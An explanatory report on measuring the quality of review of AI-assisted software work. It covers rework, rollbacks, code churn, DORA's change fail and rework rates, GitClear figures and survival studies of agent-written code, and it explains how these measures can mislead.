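# Measuring whether AI-assisted work is adequately reviewed: rework, rollbacks and correction rates

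## What later corrections can reveal about review

Organisations now use AI systems to write software, draft reports, prepare court filings and analyse data. A person or program usually checks the work before the organisation relies on it. This check, called review, misses some errors, which turn up later when a customer complains or a reader looks up a court case that does not exist. Someone then has to repair work that everyone had treated as finished. Most organisations keep some record of these repairs. The number of repairs gives some indication of how good the review was, with fewer repairs suggesting better review, but it misleads in fairly predictable ways.

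### How a change gets accepted, and how it comes back

Software development gives the clearest view of review because its tools log nearly every step. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. An author submits a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code, and the author or a tool picks one or more reviewers. The reviewers read the changed lines and comment on them, and the author revises until the reviewers accept or reject the change. An accepted change is merged into the shared code and then deployed, which means the new version is put into use.

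A coding agent may write a whole change from a short instruction, while the human "author" does little more than submit it, and another AI may comment on the result. In the summer of 2026, Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company and found that 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing.

One engineer in the same study described an AI-written fix to a mail product that solved the intended problem but would have broken how everyone views mail "like 99% of the time". The team noticed only after the change had gone in.

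That bug was an escaped defect, an error that was present during review but not caught. The team's response counts as rework, which is later effort to repair or replace work that had already been accepted. The bluntest form is a rollback, or revert, which undoes the change and restores the earlier state. A team may instead ship a hotfix, a small urgent patch on top of the faulty code, or rewrite the code over the following days. Analysts track rewriting as code churn, the share of new lines rewritten or deleted within a short period, such as two weeks.

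If a reviewer had spotted the mail bug in time, the author would still have had to fix it, but the fix would have shown that review was working. A correction rate, the share of outputs that someone corrects, therefore means little unless we know whether the corrections came before or after acceptance. A high rate before acceptance may just be a sign of careful reviewers. The same distinction applies outside software, where a published correction is roughly equivalent to a hotfix and a retraction to a rollback.

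Review is one part of oversight. The terms used here for oversight come from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), who also propose that AI companies compare defects by level of review. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs, given its volume, error rate and stakes. Oversight capacity is the people, expertise, time and tools available for it. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. A firm with plenty of able reviewers can still have a gap if it skips review because review is slow or costs money.

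### The case for counting failures

HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants and other hazardous sites from Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes leading from lagging indicators. A leading indicator comes from routine checks that people are carrying out key actions as intended, and can warn of a failure before it happens. A lagging indicator changes only after a safeguard has failed. In code review, the number of pull requests each reviewer must handle in a week is a leading indicator, while rollbacks and hotfixes are lagging indicators.

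Lagging measures are useful because they count things that actually went wrong. A mail program that no longer displays mail is clearly a failure, while the value of reviewer hours has to be argued for. Lagging measures are also hard to improve through superficial review. One engineer told Newman and colleagues that "Lots of people just rubber stamp PRs", which raises the share of changes with a review on file but does nothing to prevent rollbacks. The data are also easy to collect, because version-control systems already log reverts, incident trackers log outages and publishers print their corrections.

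The standard complaint about lagging indicators is that they arrive late. HSE says that discovering a weak control through a major incident is "too late and too costly". Chance often decides whether a failure is minor or catastrophic, so a year without disasters may be partly luck. Hopkins (2009) quotes the Baker panel, which examined safety at the oil company BP and believed that BP's reliance on after-the-fact measures had impaired its ability to notice that safety was deteriorating. HSE recommends pairing a leading and a lagging indicator for every important control, and counting near misses as well as accidents, so that lagging indicators can reveal problems before a major accident.

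That is sensible advice, though a late measure of review quality would still be useful. The bigger problem is that the number of later corrections depends on two other things besides review.

### Three factors in one number

The relationship is simple arithmetic:

**observed later corrections per output = defect rate × (1 − catch rate) × share of escaped defects that are found**

The defect rate is the number of defects per output when the work arrives for review. The catch rate is the share of those defects that review finds. The final factor is the share of the defects that review misses that users, tests, monitoring or auditors notice within the counting period. The equation holds exactly if every defect that someone finds later leads to its own correction and every correction fixes a defect. In real logs, however, one rollback can remove several bugs, and teams also rewrite sound code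 because the requirements changed.

Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software Metrics and Risk*, built a probability model that links the defects developers introduce, the effort spent on testing, the defects that testing finds, the defects that remain, and the failures that appear in use. They wanted to explain why, in a very large software system, modules with many known faults before release tended to show few afterwards, while the modules that caused trouble after release had looked clean before it. They attributed this mostly to testing effort, which had removed the faults from the "faulty" modules. Usage mattered too, since code that nobody runs reveals no faults. Given a module with fewer than 10 faults before release and 30 to 40 after, the model put a high probability on very little testing combined with very heavy use.

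A rise in later corrections can come from worse work, weaker review or better detection. The survey by Newman and colleagues provides some evidence for the first two. Developers compared their current experience with the time before AI-assisted authoring. In that comparison, 40% said they now encountered subtly incorrect code more often, while 26% said less often. Similarly, 47% said they now reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted to more often, while 19% said less often. These are perceptions from a single company, but both changes would increase later corrections, and a count of corrections alone could not distinguish between them.

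Better detection can affect correction counts more than any other factor, as it did for the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the monthly number of security fixes: 20 to 30 through 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The number rose because Mozilla had used AI models to search the existing code. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 of the bugs fixed in a single release. In the sample of bugs that Mozilla published, one was 15 years old and another was 20. The defects had escaped review long before and the browser was getting safer, so it would be wrong to take the April figure as evidence that the current reviewers were doing badly.

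### A steady 4%

The opposite mistake, missing a decline in review because the later-correction rate stays flat, is probably more dangerous for AI-assisted work. Suppose an organisation triples its output with AI. Its changes reach review with as many defects each as before, but its reviewers are stretched.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Defects at the time of review | 200 | 600 |
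| Defects that review catches | 150 | 300 |
| Escaped defects | 50 | 300 |
| Escaped defects that someone finds in the window | 40 | 120 |
| Escaped defects still unfound | 10 | 180 |
| **Later corrections per 100 changes** | **4** | **4** |
| True catch rate | 75% | 50% |
| Catch rate from known defects | 79% | 71% |

In the equation, the correction rate is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.04 for the first column and 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.04 for the second. Twice as many defects per change get past review in the second period, but people find half as large a share of them, so a manager who watches only later corrections sees 4% in both periods. The number of undiscovered defects, however, has risen from 10 to 180. If people had kept finding 80% of the escaped defects, they would have found 240, and the correction rate would have doubled to 8%.

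Detection might fall like that. Chan and colleagues point out that the checks after review may catch human errors better than AI ones. Engineers told Newman and colleagues about AI-written changes that pass every test but do damage that only someone who knows the product can see. Neither source establishes a figure of 40%, which is used here only to make the cancellation exact. Real factors will seldom offset each other exactly, but a partial offset is enough to make a serious decline in review look like noise.

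Figures from one real company show a similar pattern. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the pool of reviewers was only 1.5 times as large, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from roughly 19% to 84%.

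The amount of later correction barely changed. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the week or two after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

At least three explanations would fit that to the equation. The AI reviewers may have caught what the humans no longer looked for, the AI-written code may have had fewer defects to begin with, or more defects may remain unfound. He and colleagues take their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reverts and quick fixes miss many defects and incidents, and because a growing volume of pull requests dilutes the revert share. That seems about right. Oversight demand at the firm plainly grew faster than its human capacity, but we don't know how much capacity the AI reviewers added or how large the oversight gap is.

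### The catch rate an organisation can compute

An organisation that also records what its reviewers caught can estimate what share of the errors they caught. Software engineers have long calculated a similar rate, called defect removal efficiency, for all their pre-release checks combined, including testing. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, divides the number of defects found before release by the total of those defects and the ones customers report in the 90 days after release. If 90 defects are found before release and ten after, the rate is 90%. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology present such a figure as an approximation because one can "only count the defects you detect".

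For review in the invented organisation, the recipe gives 150 ÷ (150 + 40), or 79%, before AI and 300 ÷ (300 + 120), or 71%, with it. This is better than the flat 4% because it does fall. But it falls by less than 8 points when the true drop is 25, and many managers would tolerate 71% but not 50%.

The estimate can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose people found only a quarter of the 300 escaped defects in the AI period. There would then be 75 later corrections, and the computed catch rate would be 80%, slightly higher than before AI. Defects that nobody finds are left out of the denominator, so an organisation's review appears better when it notices fewer of its failures, and would score 100% if it noticed none.

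The length of the window has a similar effect. Jones notes that a software benchmarking group that stops counting bugs after 30 days gets higher scores than he does with 90. Even 90 days is too short for some bugs. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025) measured how long faults survived in 16 open-source projects. Many were gone within a day to a week. Those that outlasted the first day most commonly lasted from about four months to well over a year, and the method understates lifetimes. Last month's AI-written changes will therefore look cleaner than last year's human-written ones because their bugs have had less time to surface. A fair comparison counts bugs over the same number of days after each change, for both groups.

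Ordinary records are not enough to measure the true catch rate. Kovrr's *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI risk modelling, suggests either planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, or leaving a sample of work unreviewed and checking it thoroughly later. A third option is to have a second reviewer check the same work after the first. *Sequential Defect Removal Sampling*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, develops the statistics for estimating unseen defects from what successive inspectors find. In the simplest case, suppose the first reviewer finds 60 defects and an equally skilled second reviewer finds 30 of those that remain. The second found half as many as the first, which suggests that each reviewer catches about half of the defects present, that the work originally had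 about 120, and that 30 remain. This estimate assumes that every defect is equally easy to spot. The remaining defects are generally harder to spot, so the true number left is usually higher than 30.

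## The DORA survey: failed deployments and unplanned fixes

Planting errors and reviewing work twice take effort, so software teams more often watch what goes wrong after release. Many use measures from DORA, a research programme that grew out of a 2013 study of software delivery and has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. DORA surveys people who work in technology to find practices associated with fast and reliable delivery. Two of its measures count later repairs directly.

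### Two rates from the same deployments

The change fail rate is the share of deployments that go wrong and need immediate repair. For DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), respondents estimated what percentage of their releases degrade the service and then need a remedy such as a hotfix or rollback. If a team deploys 200 times in six months and ten of those deployments break something badly enough that the team has to undo or patch them, its change fail rate is 10 ÷ 200, or 5%.

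The deployment rework rate is the share of a team's deployments that were unplanned and made only to fix a problem in production (the live version that people use). The survey question covered the previous six months and specified user-facing bugs. If 24 of the same 200 deployments were unplanned bug fixes, the rate is 24 ÷ 200, or 12%.

The change fail rate counts the deployments that caused problems, and the rework rate counts the deployments that fixed them. The two can differ. A bad release that takes three attempts to fix adds one failure and three rework deployments. An urgent fix for an invoice error that has been live for two years adds to the rework rate even though no recent deployment failed.

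Both rates cover only what happens after acceptance. DORA (2024) explains in a footnote that a change stopped before production does not count as a failure, because stopping it shows that the process can detect errors. But Swarmia, which sells software for tracking engineering work, warns that some products do count builds that never reach production.

But neither rate directly measures defects per change, because one deployment can carry many changes. If each change independently has a 1% chance of breaking the service, a deployment with five changes fails about 4.9% of the time and one with ten fails about 9.6% of the time. If a team starts putting more AI-written changes into each release, its change fail rate could therefore nearly double even though its reviewers catch the same share of defects as before.

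### Why DORA added the second rate

The change fail rate has been difficult to use from the start. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, by DORA's lead (Harvey, 2026), lists the four measures in the first study, in 2014: how often teams deployed, how long a change took to reach production, how long recovery took, and the change fail rate. The researchers wanted to combine them into one score, which makes sense only if people who do well on one measure tend to do well on the rest. The change fail rate did not correlate significantly with the other three, so DORA left it out of that year's score.

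Ten years later, the change fail rate was still an outlier. DORA now found it closely correlated with the other three metrics, but statistical tests still ruled out combining all four metrics. For example, the "high" performance group in 2024 deployed more often than the "medium" group but had a change fail rate of 20%, compared with 10% for the "medium" group.

DORA had long suspected that the change fail rate was a stand-in for how much work a team has to redo, since a failed release usually leads to another change. In 2024 it tested this by adding a question about unplanned fixes. The answers correlated with the change fail rate closely enough for the two to form a reliable joint measure, which DORA called stability in 2024 and now reports in reverse, as instability. DORA moved recovery time to its other group of measures, throughput, which also includes deployment frequency and the time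 a change takes to reach production.

This makes instability a better statistical measure than either rate alone, but instability still doesn't measure review. The two answers could be correlated because of poor testing, a fragile system or a respondent's general pessimism about the product.

### AI adoption and instability

The 2024 report was the first in which DORA looked closely at AI, and the results surprised people. Stephens (2024) puts the sample at roughly 3,000 in *DORA Report 2024*, an analysis for the research firm RedMonk, which has Google as a client. DORA estimated a 7.2% fall in delivery stability and a 1.5% fall in throughput for every 25% increase in AI adoption. The 7.2% refers to the combined stability measure, so it does not mean that an extra 7.2% of deployments failed.

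Gene Kim, who worked on the original research, called these results "the DORA 2024 anomaly" and expected better practices to change them. In the next survey, the result for speed changed as he expected, but the result for stability did not.

DORA ran the survey from 13 June to 21 July 2025 and received nearly 5,000 responses. It also drew on more than 100 hours of qualitative material. Because 90% of respondents used AI at work, DORA would have learned little from comparing users with non-users. It instead scored each person's AI adoption from three questions about the previous three months: how much they relied on AI at work, how much they trusted the quality of its output, and how often they turned to it to solve a problem or complete a task. The answers to all three were correlated, so DORA treats them as a single factor.

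The researchers then estimated how two people with the same traits, environment and processes would differ if their adoption scores differed. On average, the person with the higher score reports higher throughput, a reversal of the 2024 finding, and higher instability, as in 2024.

The size of the effect is less clear. DORA gives its 2025 estimates in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. It plots each one with an 89% credible interval, the range that has an 89% probability of containing the true effect under the model. The chart doesn't print values for the estimates or intervals, but its scale only runs to 0.20. An effect of 0.1, for example, would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile. Harvey told TechTarget that the year's gains were "not a huge improvement", and the rise in instability appears on the same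 modest scale. The 2024 figures used a different unit, so readers can compare the direction of the link between AI and instability across the two reports, but can't tell whether it grew stronger or weaker.

The raw answers show how common failures were in the first place:

| Rate the respondent reported | Share of respondents: change fail rate | Share of respondents: deployment rework rate |
|---|---|---|
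| 0–2% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| 2–4% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| 4–8% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| 8–16% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 16–32% | 19.5% | 24.7% |
| 32–64% | 12.5% | 15.4% |
| Over 64% | 5.9% | 7.3% |

The median respondent falls in the 8–16% band on both measures, but about 47% put their rework rate above 16%, compared with 38% for the change fail rate. Some of the extreme answers are hard to believe, because a team is unlikely to keep releasing software when two in every three releases degrade the service. Some respondents may have misread the question.

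### What changed the effects

The effects of AI adoption varied with company conditions. DORA found that a clear and well-communicated company position on AI influenced how adoption affected throughput, and it lists such a policy among the practices that amplify AI's benefits. With internal platforms, the shared tools that a company's developers use to build and release software, performance improved even though instability increased. DORA suggests "risk compensation" as an explanation, in which teams can let more go wrong if the platform makes recovery quick and easy.

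AI adoption goes with more instability, and DORA found no evidence that instability does less harm where adoption is higher, as it might if AI-assisted teams broke things more often but repaired them so quickly that users hardly noticed. Instability still went with worse product performance and more burnout.

DORA favors the explanation that AI speeds up the writing of code while the surrounding systems stay the same. A team with a weak release process, or one that depends heavily on other teams, gains little from faster coding. This is plausible, but DORA offers it as a hypothesis. It concedes that the survey "doesn't put us in a good position to answer" why throughput recovered and stability did not.

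The 2025 results are also becoming dated. At the time, 61% of respondents said they never used AI in agent mode, where it works in the background and may change code without direct oversight. The latest report DORA listed in July 2026, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), is a guide to calculating financial returns and contains no new survey estimates. It describes a "verification tax", the time developers spend reviewing generated code because they doubt it and because there is more of it, and recommends watching the change fail rate as an early warning.

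In a worked example, the guide's sample calculator assumes that the change fail rate rises from 5% to 6% after AI adoption, with a downtime cost of $344,000 (InfoQ, 2026). Those assumptions are rather optimistic, since the best-performing group in the 2024 survey had a rate of 5% and nearly two-thirds of the 2025 respondents reported more than 8%. More recent activity data suggest some recovery. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) found that by August 2026, success rates for automated checks on teams' main code had risen from a five-year low.

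### From instability to review

Heavy AI adopters report better code quality but also higher instability. Taken at face value, this would suggest that checks between writing and deploying code are weaker because reviewers cannot keep up with AI, though that conclusion may be too hasty.

The adoption score includes trust in AI output, which is one of several reasons not to take the instability finding at face value. People with high scores may judge AI-assisted code more kindly, but that bias should, if anything, make them report fewer failures, which makes the finding a little more believable. However, people who trust AI more may also check its work less, and the combined score cannot separate the effect of using AI from the effect of trusting it, which is the most important distinction for anyone interested in review.

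DORA also did not trace any failure or fix to an AI-written change. The adoption score describes one person's habits, but the two rates cover the whole application that person works on. A developer who uses AI heavily may have colleagues who write everything by hand, or an emergency fix may have repaired code from 2019. In either case, the analysis would count the developer as a heavy AI user reporting instability.

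The association also doesn't establish that AI caused the instability. DORA adjusts for many differences between respondents, but it surveyed them at a single point in time, and teams that were already struggling might have turned to AI for help. Even if AI is the cause, weaker review may not be the reason. One developer told DORA that stakeholders now expected more work in less time, with harder deadlines. Rushed releases could fail more often even if reviewers read every change as carefully as before.

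Respondents estimate both rates, and many may never have calculated either. Swarmia notes that DORA does not clearly define "degraded service", so a team can improve its change fail rate by being laxer about what counts. Studies of recorded activity don't rely on memory, though someone still has to decide which records count as failures. Stephens (2025), in *DORA 2025*, doubts that developers can accurately judge the effectiveness of their own product or team, but regards throughput and stability as relatively consistent and measurable. That seems fair for a team that keeps logs, but it is less reassuring when the figures come from a questionnaire.

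The most awkward problem with the rework rate is that fixing bugs can make a team's score worse. Suppose two teams each make 100 planned deployments in six months, and review misses 20 user-facing bugs in each team's work. The first team ships a separate small fix for every bug, so 20 of its 120 deployments are rework, or 17%. The second fixes five bugs this way and leaves the other 15 in place, so 5 of its 105 deployments are rework, or just under 5%. The second team scores much better, even though its users are worse off. A third team that included all 20 fixes in its planned releases would have a rework rate of zero.

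The software blog Entropic Thoughts accepts counting fixes as a stand-in for counting failures, but only for teams with a good process for deciding what needs fixing and then fixing it. Teams seem least likely to meet that condition when AI has raised the volume of work. A team that is too busy to review properly may also be too busy to repair what it missed, so its rework rate could fall as its oversight gap widens.

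The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends the rework rate as an early warning of "unchecked AI-assisted development", but it is a lagging indicator because it rises only after users have encountered the bugs.

The measure can still be useful for a single team. DORA advises comparing an application with its own past instead of with other teams, which removes many of the differences that complicate the survey. The team would have to keep its definition of failure fixed and record the size of its deployments and its backlog of known bugs alongside the two rates. It could also define rework more narrowly. Barking Iguana's *Two Deploys to Ship One Feature* counts only deployments that mainly fix something a recent earlier deployment broke or did not get quite right, identified by whether they touch the same files. This excludes the two-year-old invoice error and links each repair to a recent change,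 so the team can look up who reviewed that change and how AI was used in it.

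## Code rewritten soon after it is merged: GitClear and labelled agent changes

Most software teams already have the detailed records needed to link a repair to the change that made it necessary. Version-control systems such as Git store every earlier state of a project, along with the author and date of each change. Researchers can use this history to measure rework line by line, without relying on developers' estimates as DORA does. It is considerably harder to find out whether AI wrote those lines.

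### How churn is counted

To calculate code churn, a program compares each commit (a saved change to the project) with the one before it and records the date of each new line. It then tracks those lines through later commits to check whether anyone changed or deleted them within the chosen period. If developers write 1,000 lines and change or delete 55 of them within two weeks, churn is 5.5%.

The best-known churn figures come from GitClear, a company that sells software for analysing developers' work. *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) covers 153 million lines changed between January 2020 and December 2023 in commercial customers' code and popular open-source projects, excluding trivial edits such as changes to white space. A line counts as churn if someone reverts or substantially revises it within two weeks of a developer pushing it to the shared repository.

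GitClear's churn is broader than rework, which covers only repairs to accepted work. Developers often push unfinished code to a side branch so that colleagues can comment, then revise it before it is accepted and merged. Under GitClear's definition, those revisions can count as churn, even though they may result from careful review.

### GitClear's series

| Year | Churn | Share of revised or deleted lines less than two weeks old |
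|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.3% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 3.6% | 66.7% |
| 2022 | 4.0% | 64.7% |
| 2023 | 5.5% | 71.3% |
| 2024 (projected) | 7.1% | 74.4% |

The 2024 row is a projection. Harding and Kloster published in January of that year and had a GPT-4 model fit a quadratic curve to the earlier figures. The measured rise, from 3.3% to 5.5% in three years, is still large.

The last column is less worrying than it looks. It gives the share of revised or deleted lines that were recently written, whereas churn is a share of the lines developers wrote. A project that suddenly adds a lot of code has more young code to revise, so the share in the last column can rise even if each new line is as likely to last as before.

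Harding and Kloster link the rise in churn to AI by its 0.98 correlation with use of GitHub Copilot, then the best-known AI coding assistant. But they assumed Copilot use was 0% in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023, based on published adoption figures, rather than measuring it in the projects they studied. With so few points, almost anything that rose slowly and then quickly will correlate strongly with churn. For example, the average US federal funds rate, at roughly 0.1%, 1.7% and 5% in those three years, fits about as well.

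The *2025 AI Assistant Code Quality Report* (2025) covers more code than GitClear's earlier work and again found increasing short-term churn. It also found more duplicated blocks and fewer moved lines, which GitClear treats as a sign of less code reuse. The dataset contains 211 million lines, according to GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, a list of research on the company's website. The yearly AI adoption figures still came from surveys by Stack Overflow and JetBrains, according to slides published as LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025), which add that GitClear had only just begun to collect usage data directly from AI providers.

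The most recent study, by GitClear and the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev, AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of the total, and eight measures of maintainability got worse, most clearly code reuse.

GitClear has a commercial interest in these results. Its chief executive co-wrote *Coding on Copilot*, which ends by recommending analytics tools, "including GitClear", to managers worried about code quality. The report gives its definitions and yearly figures, so this interest is no reason to dismiss the counts, but it is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions about AI from them.

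### Whose code was rewritten?

A rise in churn across whole repositories doesn't show which code caused it. Suppose AI wrote 30% of new lines in 2023, while overall churn rose from 3.6% to 5.5%. Human-written lines might still have churned at 3.6% and AI-written lines at 9.9%. Overall churn would also be 5.5% if AI-written lines churned at 3.6% and human-written lines at 6.3%.

The second possibility is plausible because developers under pressure to deliver more may write hastier code by hand, or use an AI tool to replace what they wrote themselves the week before. GitClear's mix of projects may also have changed over the period. An analyst has to know the origin of each line to tell these explanations apart.

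GitClear's January 2026 study of individual developers found that heavy AI users produced nine times as much churn as non-users, but also four to ten times as much durable code. Their churn per unit of durable code was therefore between 0.9 and 2.25 times that of non-users. GitClear cautions that the productivity difference partly reflects who uses AI most. If the strongest or busiest developers adopt it first, their output would have been unusual anyway.

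Even reliable attribution would not show whether the rewriting was a bad thing. Harding and Kloster describe churned code as "either incomplete or erroneous" when its author pushed it, but these are very different problems. A developer building a payment page might push a version with a made-up price on Monday so that a designer can try the layout, then connect it to the real price list on Thursday. Nobody made a mistake, and no reviewer should have stopped Monday's version. Because code takes less effort to write with AI, it also makes sense to build a rough version, learn from it and throw it away.

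*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examines why agent-written and human-written lines in open-source projects are later changed, by classifying the commits that modified them. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits for agent code and 32.5% for human code. Improvements and new features, a category that includes documentation, were slightly more common than fixes in both groups. These proportions cover at least five months after each merge, so the mix in the first two weeks may differ.

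They also depend on keywords in commit messages, which are a poor guide to a developer's intentions. The same researchers later checked keyword rules against hand-labelled commits in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). The rules scored only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, while three language models scored 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as the agreement between two people. The figure of roughly a third is therefore approximate, but the error would have to be very large for most rewriting to be bug fixing.

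### How researchers label agent changes

Many coding agents leave a mark on the pull requests they open, which makes a more direct comparison possible. Much of the research uses AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened on GitHub up to 1 August 2025. OpenAI's Codex opened 814,522 of them. AIDev also includes 6,618 pull requests labelled as human, for comparison.

A pull request is labelled as the work of Codex, Copilot or Cursor if the name of the branch that holds the change starts with the agent's name. Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, is identified by the bot account it uses to open pull requests, and Claude Code by a line in the description naming Claude as a co-author.

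These signals identify a pull request as agent work but don't show who wrote each line. Rahman and colleagues read the commit histories of 325 merged agent pull requests. Only the agent made substantive code changes in 67% of them, both an agent and a human did in 22%, and only a human did in 6%. The remaining 5% were unclear. Devin's label was the most reliable.

When a change has mixed authorship, the human part may be a reviewer's repair. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand. Reviewers had added commits to 7.7% of them, and in another 7.7% the agent revised its work after feedback. If a reviewer fixes a bug before the merge and the code then lasts for years, a study that relies on the label will credit the agent.

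Unlabelled AI code causes the opposite problem, because someone who pastes code from a chatbot or deletes the co-author line looks like a human author. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) removed 1,044 pull requests, nearly 16% of the total, from AIDev's human group after finding that bots or AI agents had created them. They searched for bot-like usernames and the names of AI tools and checked the matches by hand, so AI code without such traces would have stayed in the group.

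This mislabelling makes the two groups look more alike. If people rewrite 12% of agent lines and 8% of human lines, but 16% of the "human" lines come from agents, the measured human rate will be 8.6% and the gap will shrink from 4 points to 3.4. The distortion is modest at 16% but grows as unlabelled AI use becomes more common. A finding of "no difference" is therefore slightly weaker evidence that the true rates are equal than it appears.

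In January 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, proposed a more precise record. Its *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for recording AI contributions alongside human ones in a project's history, including the model used and the related conversation with the agent. Git's existing "git blame" command finds the last commit to change a given line but, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, cannot show whether a human, an AI or both made that change. Any toolmaker can adopt Cursor's format. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), an announcement by the maker of Devin, lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the standard's supporters.

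A standard like this only works if tools write the record and developers keep it, and it can't label code that projects have already merged. Rules requiring disclosure of AI use are still uncommon. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories in which 118 had an AI policy and about half of those, roughly 60, required disclosure. Without such a rule, reviewers mostly have to infer AI authorship from cues such as the description, the tests and how the contributor responds to questions.

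### How long labelled code survives

With agent code labelled, researchers can test whether people modify it sooner than human code. *Will It Survive?* tested the idea that agent code is "disposable", meaning that projects merge it quickly and then soon change or delete it. The study followed 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source projects. Unlike GitClear, it measured time from the merge, so every change it counted came after the code was accepted.

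They used survival analysis, a set of methods for studying the time until an event when it has not yet happened in some cases. The event was a line's first modification or deletion, and lines still untouched on 31 December 2025 counted as having survived at least that long. The main result is a hazard ratio, which compares how likely agent and human lines are to be modified or deleted at any given moment, among lines untouched until then. A ratio below 1 means agent lines last longer.

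Within the same repositories, the ratio was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.93. By the end of the period, people had modified 28.0% of agent lines and 34.5% of human lines. The difference came from the agents that developers supervise more closely, mainly Copilot and Codex, whose ratio was 0.76. Devin's code, at 0.95, was not clearly different from human code.

In the first 14 days, the same window GitClear uses, people modified 8.3% of lines from the supervised agents, 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of human-written lines. The hazard ratio for all agents over those two weeks was 1.01. So at least in these projects, agent code did not have the early burst of rewriting that the disposable-code idea predicts.

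The result depends on how the pull requests are weighted, though. In their main analysis, Rahman and colleagues gave every pull request equal weight, however many lines it added. They justify this with a hypothetical repository in which one human pull request adds 10,000 lines and 99 others add ten lines each. If someone reformats the large one a week later and nobody touches the rest, 91% of the lines have changed but only 1% of the pull requests have. When the researchers weighted every line equally instead, the ratio was 0.91 (confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20), so the difference was no longer statistically significant.

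Timing also complicates the comparison, because most pull requests from the supervised agents were merged later in 2025 than the human ones. When the researchers compared code only within the same repository and month, the ratio for the supervised agents moved to 0.96, but few months had enough pull requests of both kinds for a precise estimate.

Other studies disagree, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* brings several of them together:

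- Popescu and colleagues checked lines after three days, one week and three weeks, and found that human code survived better than code from every agent they studied, though the differences were small.
- Kraishan counted later commits to the most-changed file in each pull request. Code from Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor churned less than human code, while Codex and Devin were at the human level.
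- Xia and Miller followed lines in 182 repositories for up to a year. Agent code was changed or removed at about the same rate as human code, but received more bug fixes, with a hazard ratio of 1.49.
- Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for a verified fix to the same file within 30 days. Agent pull requests were more likely to need one, with an odds ratio of 1.62.

An odds ratio of 1.62 is substantial. If 10% of human pull requests needed a fix within a month, about 15% of agent pull requests would. The same agent made most of those fixes, so some of the difference may come from agents working in quick succession on the same files.

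Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of the survival analysis on their own data to find out how much of the disagreement came from measurement. They varied nine choices, such as whether to follow a line by its number or its content, whether a renamed variable counts as a modification, and whether to compare code across repositories or only within them. For the supervised agents, the choices changed the size of the effect but almost never its direction. Agent code lasted longer than human code more often than chance would explain.

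For Devin, the result depended on the researchers' analysis choices. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis across repositories showed that people modified Devin's code sooner. But lines in one project are not independent, since a single commit can change thousands of them at once. After the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 versions still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. They also applied the designs of five published studies to the same data and found that changing a single choice altered the result of each one.

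That makes it hard to judge AI code by any single survival figure, including the favourable 0.83. The case against a large, general rise in rewriting is stronger because it holds under many different analytical choices. However, both papers use agent pull requests from before August 2025, and agents have changed a good deal since.

Long survival is also weak evidence of good review. A line can remain untouched because it works, because nobody runs it, or because nobody has found its bug yet. Rahman and colleagues looked for signs of undiscovered bugs and saw none, since bug fixes were only slightly more common among the changes to agent code. But their observation period would have missed many bugs of the long-lived kind found in older projects.

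### Tracing a fix back to its cause

Churn treats a bug fix and a new feature alike. A measure of escaped defects has to pick out the fixes and then identify the changes that introduced the bugs. The usual method, known as SZZ, works backwards through the project's history:

1. Find commits that fix bugs, often by searching their messages for words such as "fix", "bug" or "crash".
2. List the lines that each fix changed or deleted.
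3. Go to the version just before the fix and use "git blame" to find the last commit that touched each of those lines.
4. Mark that earlier commit as the one that introduced the bug.
5. Find the pull request it belonged to and check whether the label says agent or human.

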